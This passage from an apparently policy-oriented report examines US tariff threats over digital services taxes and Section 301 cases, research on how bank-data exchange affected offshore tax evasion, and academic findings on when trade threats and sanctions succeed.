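France did not back down. Trump had threatened a 100% tariff on French wine before the announcement, and Macron had said that France would not bow to pressure. In October the National Assembly's finance committee voted to raise the tax from 3% to 15%, which would increase its yield from about €890 million to nearly €4 billion, according to *La taxe GAFAM pourrait passer de 3 % à 15 %* (Erculisse, 2026). On 30 October deputies also voted 11 to 10, against the government's advice, to adopt a separate tax on the volume of data that companies send to French internet users. Neither vote was final, and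 both are better evidence of the mood in parliament than of French policy. Still, the timing and size of the proposed increase suggest that the legislators who backed it did not take the threat seriously.

The British government was more hesitant. Its 2% digital services tax raised more than £800 million in the 2024–25 financial year, up from £678 million a year earlier, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump threatens 100 per cent tariffs on European countries over tech taxes*. Trump had threatened Britain over the tax before and had not followed through. In August the administration insisted that the 100% tariff was "not a bluff", and Britain signalled that it was willing to reconsider, as Ventura (2026) reported in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*. Campaign groups then urged the prime minister to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies,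 in a letter that Tax Justice UK published as *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026). *UK Autumn Budget 2026*, by Amdor, Brown and colleagues (2026), lists changes to corporate taxes and VAT among the headline measures of the 28 October budget but none to the digital services tax, so Britain had probably kept it.

The dispute grew in November, when António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed an EU-wide digital tax to help pay for the EU's budget from 2028 to 2034. The rate would be 3%, with thresholds of €750 million in worldwide revenue and €50 million from digital services in the EU. The US State Department objected on 26 November, as EU leaders met to discuss the proposal.

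InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ αντιτίθενται στον ψηφιακό φόρο που συζητά η ΕΕ* (2026) reports that France, Italy, Spain and Denmark supported the plan, while Germany, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands had reservations. Ireland, where most of the large American technology companies have their European headquarters, firmly opposed it. The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen claimed "broad support" after the meeting, but the leaders did not agree on a budget. Costa wanted a final deal by the end of the year.

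The tax requires unanimous approval, so the United States has to persuade only one member to block it. But Ireland would have opposed the tax even without an American threat, so an Irish veto would be poor evidence that the threat worked.

The United States had evidently not imposed the 100% tariff by early December. On 25 November it proposed a 15% rate for European goods, the same as in the trade deal.

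A threat this large needs very little credibility to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that a 100% tariff would cost Britain £20 billion a year. Giving up £800 million of revenue would be worthwhile if Britain saw even a 5% chance that keeping the tax would bring the tariff and dropping the tax would prevent it. Britain may have thought the chance was lower, since such a tariff would also hurt American importers and Trump would have needed a new legal basis for it. Or it may have doubted that dropping the tax would protect it.

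### Rebuilding the tariffs in November

Also on 25 November, USTR announced findings against 14 economies that make up about 65% of foreign GDP. It had opened the cases in March, held hearings in May and received more than 1,000 comments. It complained of "structural excess capacity", meaning that government policies keep factories producing more than a free market would support.

The investigations examined particular industries, but the tariffs would cover all goods from each economy unless USTR exempts them. The table takes its comparison with the old tariffs from Hunton and its alternative rates from Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026).

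| Economy | Tariff under IEEPA | Proposed Section 301 tariff | Alternative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 15% | 15% | Up to 20% if USTR finds its commitments unsatisfactory |
| South Korea | 15% | Up to 15% | Up to 25% on the same condition |
| Taiwan | 20% | Up to 15% | Up to 25% on the same condition |
| China | 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 40% on the same condition |
| India | 25% | Up to 25% | 17% if it signs a trade agreement |
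| Singapore | 10% | Up to 20% | 10% if it signs a trade agreement |
| Vietnam | 20% | Up to 35% | 20% if it signs a trade agreement |

The immediate increase would be smaller than these rates, because the forced-labour tariffs count towards them. Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity* (2026) puts the increase at between 2.5 and 8 percentage points for most of the economies. Comments are due by 5 January 2027, and hearings begin on 25 January. The tariffs have no effective date yet, according to Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026).

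Canada could drop its tax within a week, but no government can eliminate excess capacity that quickly. The proposal's leverage comes from the alternative rate. South Korea would face another ten percentage points if USTR judged its commitments unsatisfactory, and Singapore could halve its rate by signing an agreement. Once USTR has completed a Section 301 case, it can adjust the tariff without starting over, which restores some of the speed lost to the Supreme Court's ruling.

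### Brazil's payment system and its aircraft

USTR opened one such case, against Brazil, on 15 July 2025 at Trump's direction. It covered six subjects: digital trade and payments, preferential tariffs, corruption, intellectual property, ethanol and illegal deforestation. A public hearing followed in September, but the two governments did not hold consultations until April 2026. Mondaq's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices In Six Issue Areas Actionable* reports that USTR found against Brazil on all six and proposed a 25% tariff.

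One of USTR's complaints concerns Pix, an instant payment system that Brazil's central bank owns, operates and regulates. The central bank requires every financial institution with more than 500,000 accounts to use Pix and to display it at least as prominently as rival services. USTR also objected to secret court orders that told American social media companies to remove political content and suspend users. It made no finding for the time being on Brazil's restrictions on sending personal data abroad.

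*Brasil rebate EUA e diz que tarifaço prejudicaria empresas americanas* (2026) reports Brazil's reply that Visa and Google's payment service both operate within Pix, and that the US Federal Reserve runs its own public instant payment system. On the court orders, Brazil argued that confidentiality protects investigations and that any company operating abroad has to obey local law. Visa and Google's participation is a good answer to the charge that Pix shuts out American companies, but it doesn't address the objection that the central bank makes the rules for a market in which it also competes.

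The US demand on Brazil is unclear. In 2025 Brazil faced a 50% tariff, most of which Trump imposed to punish it for prosecuting its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. The Supreme Court struck that tariff down too, and the Section 301 tariff partly replaced it, according to Telegraph India's *US proposes 25% punitive tariffs on Brazil's imports over 'unfair trade practices'*. Brazil's president can't end a prosecution or withdraw a court order, and with six disputes to settle, his government can't easily tell which concession would bring the tariff down.

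In June 2026 USTR proposed to exempt Brazilian aircraft, beef and coffee. The November proposal would change the action by putting a 10% tariff on certain finished aircraft and a separate charge on some sugar, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). Comments are due by 30 December. Radar Digital's *US proposes new tariffs and Brazil denounces pressure over Pix* (2026) reports that Brazil saw this as pressure to change its rules on Pix and digital trade, and was considering countermeasures.

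### Whether it still pays to yield

Trump tried to raise $p$, the chance of the penalty after a refusal, by announcing that his tariff would override trade deals, so that no country could avoid it by pointing to an agreement it had already signed. But he also told every government that an agreement with him might not protect it, which raises $q$, the chance of the penalty after yielding.

With the illustrative loss of £20 billion, suppose Britain puts $p$ at 30%. If it thinks giving up the tax would reduce the risk to 5%, yielding avoids an expected loss of £5 billion and costs £800 million. If it thinks the risk would fall only to 27%, yielding avoids an expected loss of just £600 million, so Britain should keep the tax even though the threat is equally serious.

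Canada's experience supports the pessimistic estimate, and India's does so more weakly. India abolished its last digital levy in April 2025, but USTR has now proposed a tariff of up to 25% on Indian goods over a different issue. Removing the tax settled that dispute without preventing a new one. Clayton and colleagues' model of a dominant country's demands would predict a similar outcome.

The November proposals, however, suggest that agreements with the United States still have some value, even if a president claims the right to override them. After the Supreme Court removed the legal basis for the old tariffs, USTR could have asked the EU, Japan or South Korea for more than the 15% they had agreed to, but it did not. Singapore and Vietnam, which have no finished agreement, face higher rates than before.

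Targets can also protect themselves by making their concessions conditional. The EU's law implementing the trade deal grants the tariff cuts only while the United States keeps its own commitments. France's promise in 2021 worked similarly. Canada, by contrast, cancelled its first collection before it had any commitment from the United States.

The Supreme Court's ruling may have made American promises a little more valuable. Under IEEPA, Trump could impose a new tariff on a country the day after it yielded. Under Section 301, he generally needs a new investigation for each new complaint, which takes months and gives importers a chance to object. This requirement makes his threats less immediate, but it also gives a government that yields some protection against the next threat, at least until USTR has completed a case against it.

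## Whether the new rules changed behaviour

Unlike Canada's repeal of its digital services tax, a tax haven's promise to exchange account data achieves little by itself, because the aim is to make people pay tax on money they used to hide. Automatic exchange seems to have exposed a great deal of that money, but some owners moved it to places that don't report, some bought property, and some hold it through companies whose owners the banks often fail to identify.

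In *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, Johannesen and Zucman (2014) try to measure how many people moved their money to avoid agreements to exchange bank information. They start with the case of one of the richest people in France, who had two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. In the months after France and Switzerland agreed in August 2009 to exchange bank information on request, somebody taped her discussing the accounts with her wealth manager. He thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it home, and suggested Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, which had no such agreement with France. The money returned to France only after the tapes became public.

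### What bank deposits can show

Nobody can observe tax evasion directly, so most researchers track bank deposits. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, collects quarterly figures on what residents of one country hold in another country's banks.

The usual method compares pairs of countries before and after a rule takes effect. Suppose French deposits in Switzerland fall from €100 million to €80 million after a treaty, while deposits between countries without a treaty fall from €100 million to €90 million. A financial crisis might explain the fall that both groups share. The estimated effect of the treaty is the remaining difference, $80/90 - 1$, or a fall of about 11%.

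Johannesen and Zucman do this for many pairs at once with the equation

$$\log D_{ijq} = \alpha + \beta S_{ijq} + \gamma_{ij} + \theta_q + \epsilon_{ijq}.$$

Here $D_{ijq}$ is the amount that residents of country $i$ hold in haven $j$ in quarter $q$, and $S_{ijq}$ is one if the two have a treaty and zero otherwise. The term $\gamma_{ij}$ accounts for lasting differences between pairs, such as distance, and $\theta_q$ accounts for anything that affects every pair in the same quarter. The constant is $\alpha$, and $\epsilon_{ijq}$ is what the equation leaves unexplained. The estimate of $\beta$ is $-0.1156$, so a treaty reduced deposits by about 11%.

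This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. To test this, Johannesen and Zucman repeated it on deposits that banks hold with each other, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion. Treaties had no effect on those deposits, so general trouble in the havens that signed them probably doesn't explain the result.

But a fall in deposits can mean several things. Suppose a German has €1 million hidden in a bank in Isla, the invented banking centre, and Isla agrees to start reporting to Germany.

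| What the owner does | German deposits in Isla | Does Germany learn of the money? |
|---|---|---|
| Declares the account and leaves it open | No change | Yes |
| Declares the money and brings it home | Fall | Yes |
| Moves it to a country that does not report | Fall | No |
| Buys a flat in London | Fall | No |
| Puts the account in the name of a Panamanian company | Fall | Only if the bank identifies and reports the owner |

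*Exchange of information and bank deposits in international financial centres* (McCauley, 2019), a response to an OECD study, asked whether a fall in deposits is necessary or sufficient for better compliance. The table suggests it is neither. Deposits are also only part of what people keep offshore. In Switzerland they made up about a quarter of foreigners' funds, and the rest was in shares and bonds.

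### Exchange on request

In April 2009 the G20 threatened sanctions against havens that did not sign at least 12 treaties on exchanging information. By the end of the year, havens had signed more than 300. Johannesen and Zucman tracked deposits in 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011. The 11% fall they found is an average across depositors, including companies that were not evading tax. They assume that tax evaders owned about half of the deposits, which would mean the evaders' deposits fell by roughly 22%.

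Most of this money seems to have gone to other havens. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion between 2007 and 2011. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard and lost 15% of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60%. Each additional treaty that a country signed with a haven was associated with a 1.2% rise in its residents' deposits in havens that had no treaty with that country. The 12-treaty minimum made moving deposits easy, because a haven could meet it and still offer secrecy to the residents of most countries.

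Tax evaders who left their money where it was also ran little risk, since a tax authority had to suspect someone before it could ask about them. From 2006 to 2010, the United States made only 894 such requests under more than 80 treaties. In 2008, a single Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

Menkhoff and Miethe (2017), in *Tax Evasion in New Disguise?*, found a larger effect using data on 1,397 pairs of countries. Treaties reduced deposits in havens by 27.5%, but the effect faded, and treaties signed after 2010 had no effect. Transfers between havens could not fully explain the pattern, and there was no sign that the money had become legal. Menkhoff and Miethe conclude that evaders had found new ways to disguise their income.

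### Estimates for automatic exchange

Automatic exchange requires no prior suspicion, so it should deter more people. *Exchange of Information and Bank Deposits in International Financial Centres* (O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer, 2019), the OECD study that McCauley discussed, found that deposits in these centres fell by $410 billion, or 24%, between mid-2008 and early 2019. More than half of the fall came by mid-2011, years before automatic exchange began under the CRS, so the total is weak evidence of the new rules' effect. The study's regression links the start of automatic exchange in 2017 and 2018 to a 22% fall in deposits.

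Casi, Spengel and Stage (2018), in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard*, used a shorter period, from late 2014 to the third quarter of 2017, to exclude the effects of earlier treaties and of FATCA's introduction. They compared six havens with 23 other places and measured the change after each one passed its CRS law. Beer, Coelho and Leduc (2019), at the International Monetary Fund, used data going back to 1995.

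| Study | Fall in haven deposits from exchange on request | Fall from automatic exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Johannesen and Zucman | 11% | Not studied |
| Menkhoff and Miethe | 27.5%, fading over time | Similar at first to the earlier treaties |
| O'Reilly and colleagues | 9% to 10% | 22%, or about 17% after allowing for FATCA |
| Beer, Coelho and Leduc | Not statistically significant | 25% |
| Casi and colleagues | Not studied | 11.9% |

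The estimates differ partly because researchers disagree about which jurisdictions count as havens. Johannesen and Zucman treat Belgium and Chile as havens, but Casi and colleagues put them in the comparison group. The estimates also depend on the dates used, since some people will move their money when a law passes and others only when the first reports go out. Casi and colleagues' estimate rises to 27.9% when they exclude EU members, which had already been exchanging some information under the Savings Directive.

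The OECD had a reason to want good news about its own standard, but economists at another institution found an effect of about the same size. McCauley had two objections to the OECD study. First, it counted two jurisdictions as exchanging data once each had started exchanging with any jurisdiction, even if they were not exchanging with each other, which may have made the estimated effect too small. Second, people and companies also move offshore deposits for reasons unrelated to tax. A change in how American banks pay for deposit insurance moved about half a trillion dollars out of offshore deposits, more than the whole $410 billion fall, though the two sums may not cover the same places.

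### Money that owners declared

A few governments have data that show more directly whether people declared their income. From 2005, EU residents with Swiss accounts paid a withholding tax on their interest unless they chose to declare it at home. Switzerland published the totals, and Johannesen and Zucman used them to test whether the treaties had an effect. In 2011, French residents earned 324 million francs of interest in Switzerland and declared 33 million, or about 10%. The share that Europeans declared had risen since 2006, but no faster for residents of countries that had signed a treaty with Switzerland than for those of countries that hadn't. In Switzerland, at least, exchanging information on request seems to have done little to get people to declare their interest.

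The American campaign that began with UBS had a clearer result. O'Reilly and colleagues summarise a 2018 study of IRS records, which found that about 60,000 people disclosed accounts worth around $120 billion, and that these disclosures brought in $0.7 billion to $1 billion of additional tax. The campaign combined prosecutions, summonses, treaties and reduced penalties, so nobody can credit the result to any one of them.

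The best evidence on automatic exchange comes from Denmark, where the tax authority gave researchers at the EU Tax Observatory access to its data. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026) reports their estimates that automatic exchange closed about 70% of the country's offshore tax gap and that the offshore wealth hidden from the authorities fell to about a third of its earlier level. Yet offshore wealth as a whole has not shrunk since the CRS began. Many owners have apparently left their money where it was, and their tax authorities can now see it. A study of deposits alone would have missed this, which is a good reason to trust the Danish result more than any figure in the table above.

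Other countries may not do as well. The result depends on the quality of the data a tax authority receives and on whether it has the staff and systems to use them. Some poorer countries receive no data because a country must be able to send CRS data to get any.

### Money that moved out of reach

Casi and colleagues found that after the CRS took effect without the United States, deposits held in American banks by residents of EU and OECD countries rose by 10.9% compared with deposits in other non-havens. In the version they published in 2020, about $45 billion left the havens and about $55 billion arrived in the United States.

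The similar amounts make relocation plausible, but nobody traced the money. American deposits had also risen strongly in 2013, before any country had adopted the CRS, so they can rise for other reasons. Casi and colleagues did not test how much of the money leaving the havens returned to its owners' home countries, because they lacked good data.

Coarse data can also hide relocation. Using data from havens that report household deposits separately, *Tackling tax evasion* found that households had moved money to havens outside automatic exchange. The movement did not show up in data from a larger group of havens, which report households together with companies and other non-banks. Finding no relocation in combined figures is therefore weak evidence that none took place.

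Some owners can keep their money in a participating haven and change the country where they appear to live instead. A few countries sell citizenship, for as little as $100,000. If a German uses a purchased passport to convince a Swiss bank that she lives in the Caribbean, the bank sends its report there instead of to Germany. Parrinello cites a 2021 study which found that haven deposits from countries with such schemes rose by about 50% after the schemes began.

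Other owners bought assets that banks don't report, such as property. The CRS does not cover property, so an owner who sells shares to buy a house in London no longer appears in the banks' reports. Researchers at the EU Tax Observatory estimate that about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, some $45 billion, went into British property.

FATCA had a similar effect on Americans, some of whom had been round-tripping, or investing at home through a haven. De Simone, Lester and Markle (2019), in *Transparency and Tax Evasion*, found that investment in American shares from havens fell by between $7.8 billion and $15.3 billion after FATCA. They also found signs of more investment in property and art, which FATCA does not cover. The fall is therefore good evidence that FATCA made round-tripping unattractive, but only part of the money may have become taxable.

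By January 2026, 50 countries had committed to exchanging data on property, with the first exchanges expected in 2028. They will share only information that is "readily available", and no bank or other third party will report it in a standard form, so it will probably be patchier than the data on bank accounts.

### Paper compliance and how to detect it

Havens met the G20's 2009 demand partly by signing treaties with each other. A treaty between Jersey and the British Virgin Islands, for example, does not help French tax inspectors. Johannesen and Zucman found that almost a third of the treaties havens signed that year were with other havens, and that these treaties had no effect on deposits.

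The OECD then organised peer reviews, which assess whether treaties are properly drafted and enforced. Of 861 treaties and amendments signed between 2004 and mid-2011, reviewers had judged 68% compliant and 13% non-compliant by November 2011, and had not yet reached the rest. These reviews can catch a missing clause, or a domestic law that stops officials from obtaining bank records. They are much less useful when the standard is weak, because a haven could pass by answering every request properly even if foreign governments rarely knew enough to make one.

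The CRS is a stronger standard, so more depends on enforcement. Parrinello reports a 2023 study by Alstadsæter, Casi, Miethe and Stage that compared havens with strong and weak enforcement. Strong enforcement increased the money that owners brought home by up to 73%. Where enforcement was weak, owners did not respond to the CRS. Because these havens had all adopted the same standard, this is the most direct evidence that adopting a law does not change behaviour without enforcement.

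A bank can follow the standard's rules on companies and still report very little. It must identify the owners of a "passive" company, which mainly holds investments, but not those of an "active" one, which does real business. A company counts as active if less than half of its income and less than half of its assets are passive. The company classifies itself when it opens the account, and the bank is supposed to check. But a careful check costs the bank money and may drive the client away. In a sample of 16 countries, companies and other entities held 3% of reported accounts but 48% of reported wealth, and entities classed as active held about half of that 48%.

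A bank can also pass its reporting duty to another firm. Bomare and Collin (2025), whose work Parrinello summarises, studied leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man. The bank did not have to report 81% of the wealth belonging to residents of CRS countries, because the rules made investment funds, trust companies and wealth managers responsible for reporting it. Clients control some of these firms, so a tax evader can effectively be responsible for reporting his own wealth.

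An auditor with access to the bank's files could test such arrangements by comparing a company's stated business with the payments through its account, or by finding out who controls the fund that is meant to report. A foreign tax authority has only the records it receives, so if a bank leaves an account out, the authority has no record to match. In the countries that shared figures, authorities could match 82% to 96% of individuals' accounts to a taxpayer, but Denmark and Britain could match only 60% of reportable passive entities to their true owners.

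One way to find omissions is to compare the total wealth that havens report with an estimate of the total they hold. The EU Tax Observatory's preliminary estimate is that the reported total is about 40% lower. Nobody can observe the wealth held directly, and the comparison can't show which banks or clients are responsible for the gap. Outsiders can't check a particular exchange either, because only the two governments involved see the data.

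Parrinello proposes that banks report every account they hold instead of leaving some to smaller firms. Banks already collect much of the necessary information under money-laundering rules, and they have more reputation to lose than those firms do. The change would make it harder for clients to report on themselves, but banks could still accept a false claim that a company is active. Catching false claims requires audits inside the havens, and a haven's government has little reason to pay for audits that drive away its banks' clients unless another state penalises it for not doing them.

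## When such pressure succeeds

A government can pass a law and then not enforce it, so a success rate means little without a definition of success. Research on American trade threats handles this problem unusually well because it records whether each agreement took effect.

### Success rates in trade and sanctions

Elliott and Bayard (1994), in *Reciprocity and Retaliation in U.S. Trade Policy*, assess Section 301 cases that ended between 1975 and 1993. They count 35 of 72 cases as successes, meaning that the United States achieved its negotiating aims at least in part.

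Elliott and Richardson (1997), in *Determinants and Effectiveness of "Aggressively Unilateral" U.S. Trade Actions*, added 15 cases and sorted the outcomes into four grades. In 12 cases the two sides reached no agreement. In 30 they reached one, but the target later reversed it or never properly carried it out. In 34 they settled some of the issues, and in 11 nearly all of them. Only the last two grades count as successes, so 45 of the 87 cases succeeded, or 52%. Counting every agreement as a success would have raised the rate to 86%.

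American negotiators obtained 75 trade agreements, but 30 of them failed in practice, which gives a rough measure of how often compliance exists only on paper. Brazil, for example, promised new patent and copyright laws by fixed dates in 1994 and 1995, but its congress missed both deadlines.

The best-known study of sanctions more generally is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1990), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. It covers 115 episodes since the First World War, most of them over foreign policy. It scores each outcome and the sanctions' contribution to it from one to four, then multiplies the two scores. About a third of the episodes reached nine or more, which the study counts as a success.

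The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed their 40 successes in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five. He thought military force had decided the outcome in 18, and he found no evidence in eight that the target had conceded what the sender wanted. He excluded six because they did not meet his definition of economic sanctions, and found three impossible to judge. His objection about force is serious for wars and coups, but it hardly affects disputes over tax or banking rules, where invasion was not a realistic prospect.

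*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a much larger dataset of 1,412 cases, including 567 in which the sender only made a threat. Almost half of the 1,412 are trade disputes. The outcome is known in only 1,024 cases, so the table gives two rates for each of the paper's definitions. The lower rate counts every unknown or unfinished case as a failure.

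| Data | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott and Bayard | 72 Section 301 cases | The United States achieves its aims at least in part | 49% |
| Elliott and Richardson | 87 Section 301 cases | The target keeps an agreement on at least some of the issues | 52% |
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott | 115 sanctions episodes | A combined score of at least 9 out of 16 | About a third |
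| Pape's recount | The same 115 | The target concedes because of the sanctions, not force | About 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict definition | 1,412 threats and sanctions | The target gives way partly or fully | 27% to 37.5% |
| Morgan and colleagues, broad definition | The same 1,412 | As above, or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 41% to 56% |

The broad definition is generous, because the sender in a negotiated settlement has usually conceded something too. Counting cases also gives some campaigns far more weight than others. When the United States pressed members of the International Criminal Court to exempt Americans from prosecution, Morgan and colleagues recorded a separate case for each country. That campaign makes up 71 of the 186 non-trade cases they found between 2000 and 2005.

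### Threats that leave no record

Some of the most effective threats never appear in any dataset, because a finance ministry that expects one may drop its plan before anyone says anything in public. A government that expects a threat to fail may also never make it.

Suppose Northland, the invented large country, objects to 100 foreign rules. Forty governments change theirs as soon as Northland's ambassador complains. Northland considers another 30 disputes hopeless and does not pursue them. It publicly threatens the remaining 30 governments, and 15 yield. A researcher who counts only public threats would record a success rate of 50%, although Northland got its way in 55 of the 100 disputes and had almost no chance in the 30 it avoided.

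Elliott and Richardson acknowledge both gaps and say they cannot tell which is larger. They also borrow an explanation from research on lawsuits for why the rate is near one half. If both sides expect the plaintiff to win, the defendant settles early, and if both expect the plaintiff to lose, the plaintiff doesn't sue. The cases that go ahead are therefore mostly those with uncertain outcomes.

This matters most to a government that wants to use leverage for a new purpose. The success rate of about 50% comes from demands that American officials thought worth making, so it is probably too optimistic for a kind of demand that governments have so far avoided because it looked hopeless.

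Morgan and colleagues recorded threats partly to capture successes that a dataset of imposed sanctions alone would miss. Of the 576 successes under their broad definition, 262, or nearly half, came before the sender had imposed any sanctions.

Selection also explains why carrying out a threat looks so ineffective. China Daily reports a Peterson Institute analysis in which actual retaliation under Section 301 worked less than 20% of the time. Most targets willing to yield had presumably done so before retaliation began, leaving the more stubborn ones. The figure also excludes any effect on other governments that were watching.

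Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues give two main reasons why studies disagree about what makes sanctions work. One is selection, and the other is that many findings depend on the statistical model. A condition for success therefore deserves more trust when different kinds of evidence support it.

### Dependence on the sender

Unequal dependence passes that test fairly well. In the Section 301 cases that succeeded, the target's exports to the United States averaged 8.2% of its national product, compared with 4.7% in those that failed. Elliott and Richardson estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in this share (6.9 percentage points) raised the chance of success by about 13.5 points. The amount of trade in dispute made no difference. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of foreign aid and sanctions, cites a similar result from Bapat and colleagues, who found that threats of severe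 costs were far more effective than threats of milder ones.

Political scientists such as Beth Simmons and Daniel Drezner trace power over other countries' regulation to market size. Outsiders value access to a large market, and its government can usually do without any one of them. This explains why the United States is so often the state applying pressure, but size is a poor guide to the outcome of a particular dispute. The European Union's economy is many times larger than Switzerland's, yet its stock-exchange penalty failed because the Swiss could replace what they had lost. The outcome seems to depend on how much the target needs the particular thing withheld and how quickly it can find a substitute.

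Dependence also determines whether the target can retaliate. In the cases that Elliott and Richardson studied, only the European Community and Canada retaliated against American sanctions, three times between them, and the United States never escalated in reply. Section 301 was little used after the World Trade Organization (WTO) was created in 1995, until President Trump revived it in 2017. China answered his tariffs with its own, and he imposed more (Cato Institute, 2022). The older success rates therefore come from a period when targets rarely had much power to retaliate, or rarely used it.

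Weaker states sometimes threaten stronger ones. In *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, Mertens calculates that 21% of sanctions come from states or coalitions with fewer material resources than their target. He finds that these senders face a higher risk of retaliation but can lower it by first winning the support of an international organisation. Such support shows the target that other members might join in, and it makes retaliation harder to justify.

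Coalitions also seem to win more often. By Morgan and colleagues' strict definition of success, 51% of multilateral sanctions succeeded, compared with 31% of unilateral ones. Some of this gap may exist because states can find partners more easily for a reasonable demand than for an outrageous one.

### The ability and the will to punish

A large market gives a government little power unless the government can legally close it to a particular bank or country. David Bach and Abraham Newman argue that a regulator also needs expertise, a clear mandate and the authority to impose penalties. The book chapter *Power in International Tax Politics* uses this idea of regulatory capacity to explain why the EU has had much less influence over tax havens than the United States has, despite an internal market of similar size.

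The EU's member states control taxation, so the Commission cannot penalise a foreign bank or government for helping people evade tax. France also cannot act alone against Luxembourg, because EU law forbids members to discriminate against one another. The chapter concludes that American domestic politics largely determines the content of global tax policy, while other governments' preferences affect only how the United States enforces it.

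This fits the dispute over bank secrecy, which the larger EU members could not win until FATCA gave them an opportunity. But capacity is not enough by itself, since the Commission had the authority to penalise Swiss stock exchanges and still failed. Capacity also includes the ability to check the result, and even the IRS depends on what foreign banks report to do this.

A government that can punish another jurisdiction may not want to. Hakelberg examined tax negotiations at the OECD between 1996 and 2014 and found that a great power becomes much more likely to threaten tax havens when two conditions are both met. First, domestic politics prevents it from shifting the tax burden onto wages and consumption. A government that can easily replace lost revenue by raising sales tax has less reason to pursue money hidden offshore. Second, the new rules could benefit its own banks or multinationals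 at the expense of foreign competitors.

FATCA fits the second condition well, because it required much more of foreign banks than of American ones. A great power may be most willing to enforce abroad the rules that burden its own firms least, which should worry anyone who hopes it will use its leverage for a shared goal.

Hakelberg's conditions concern the decision to threaten, so they help explain which cases are available to study, but not which of those succeed. They also fit cases outside tax evasion less well. For example, American threats over digital services taxes protect American multinationals, as the second condition would predict, but have little to do with how the United States divides its tax burden.

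### Allies inside the target: Japan's large-store law

Pressure can also work by strengthening people in the target country who already want the change. *Two-level games and bargaining outcomes* (Schoppa, 1993) builds on Robert Putnam's description of international negotiations as two games that leaders play at once, one with foreigners and one at home. A foreign demand can change opinions inside the target country, or combine several issues into a package that wins support no single part could. Schoppa adds that a negotiator can bring new people into a decision that a few officials and lobbyists used to control, and can present a foreign demand as the solution to a problem people at home already complain about.

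His evidence comes from the Structural Impediments Initiative, talks that the United States and Japan began in 1989. One subject was Japan's Large-Scale Retail Store Law of 1973. A company that wanted to open a large shop had to notify the government and then, in practice, negotiate with nearby small shopkeepers, who could delay the shop for years or make the company reduce its floor space. Upham's *Privatized Regulation* treats the law as an example of a state letting private parties do its regulating.

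American officials opposed Japan's law restricting large shops because they believed such shops would sell more imports, and the toy chain Toys "R" Us wanted to open in Japan. The law also had Japanese opponents. Supermarket chains wanted to expand, consumers were paying high prices, and officials at the trade ministry were already considering changes. Ito lists the law among disputes in which an American victory would help American producers and Japanese consumers at the expense of Japanese producers.

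In 1990 Japan agreed to limit the approval process to 18 months, and soon shortened this to about a year. Toys "R" Us opened its first Japanese shop in December 1991, and Japan replaced the law in 2000. The same talks achieved much less on *keiretsu*, groups of allied companies that prefer to buy from one another, because few influential Japanese wanted to break them up.

This comparison is more informative than most because the United States made both demands of the Japanese government at the same time. The size of the US market and Japan's dependence on it therefore cannot explain the different results. The comparison doesn't show that the American threat was necessary, since the domestic opponents might eventually have won without it, but the pressure probably made the reform happen sooner.

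The reform also changed what people did, unlike many of the agreements in the Section 301 record. Smitka writes in *Japan's Retail Revolution* that roadside stores, malls and convenience chains have replaced most of the neighbourhood shops that the law protected. Cars must have contributed too, since people once shopped on foot or by bicycle. A company that wants to build a shop will use a new right to do so without a foreign inspector forcing it, whereas a banker who has to report his own clients has a reason not to comply.

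### What the sender asks for

Narrow demands should succeed more often, because the target knows exactly what to do and the sender can see whether it has complied. The trade record partly supports this. The United States succeeded in 20 of 27 cases when it complained about a border measure on goods, such as a quota or an import ban, and in 25 of 60 when it complained about anything else, including subsidies, services and copyright. After controlling for other factors, Elliott and Richardson estimated that border cases were about 44 percentage points more likely to succeed, the largest effect they found.

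Being easy to check may not explain this advantage. Taxes and subsidies are much more visible than informal regulatory barriers, yet cases about them were no more successful. Elliott and Richardson suggest that border measures were simple and familiar, and that other governments saw complaints about them as more legitimate. Border measures may also have fewer domestic defenders than health rules or copyright law.

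Most of the demands in this report concern domestic regulation, which is harder to change through pressure. A duty to report bank accounts is a domestic regulation about a service, and so would be a duty to report the use of computing power. The figures come from trade disputes of the 1970s to 1990s and may not carry over exactly, but they give no reason to expect these demands to succeed 74% of the time, as demands about border measures did.

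How the sender delivers its demand seems to matter less than politicians assume. Elliott and Richardson found no evidence that explicit public threats helped, even when the United States published a list of goods it would tax. They suggest that such threats may have stiffened resistance. American officials may also have saved public threats for their most difficult cases, which would make the threats look less effective than they were. Cases that the US Trade Representative opened without waiting for an industry complaint succeeded more often, by about 24 percentage points, although the evidence is weak.

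### Legitimacy and the next demand

Pelc (2010), in *Constraining Coercion?*, tests whether targets resist threats they regard as illegitimate. He cannot observe what ministers think, so he treats an American trade threat as illegitimate if the United States acted alone when it could have used a multilateral procedure. Among American trade measures between 1975 and 2000, acting alone in such cases reduced the likelihood of a concession by more than 34%, after controlling for the material pressure on the target.

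Governments also had a practical reason to resist. Those that refused an illegitimate demand were 25% less likely to face similar measures over the next five years. Pelc's explanation is that a government that gives in to a unilateral threat shows that threats work on it, whereas one that obeys a ruling by an international panel shows that it respects the rules. Some of the difference may be because the governments that resisted were better at defending themselves in general.

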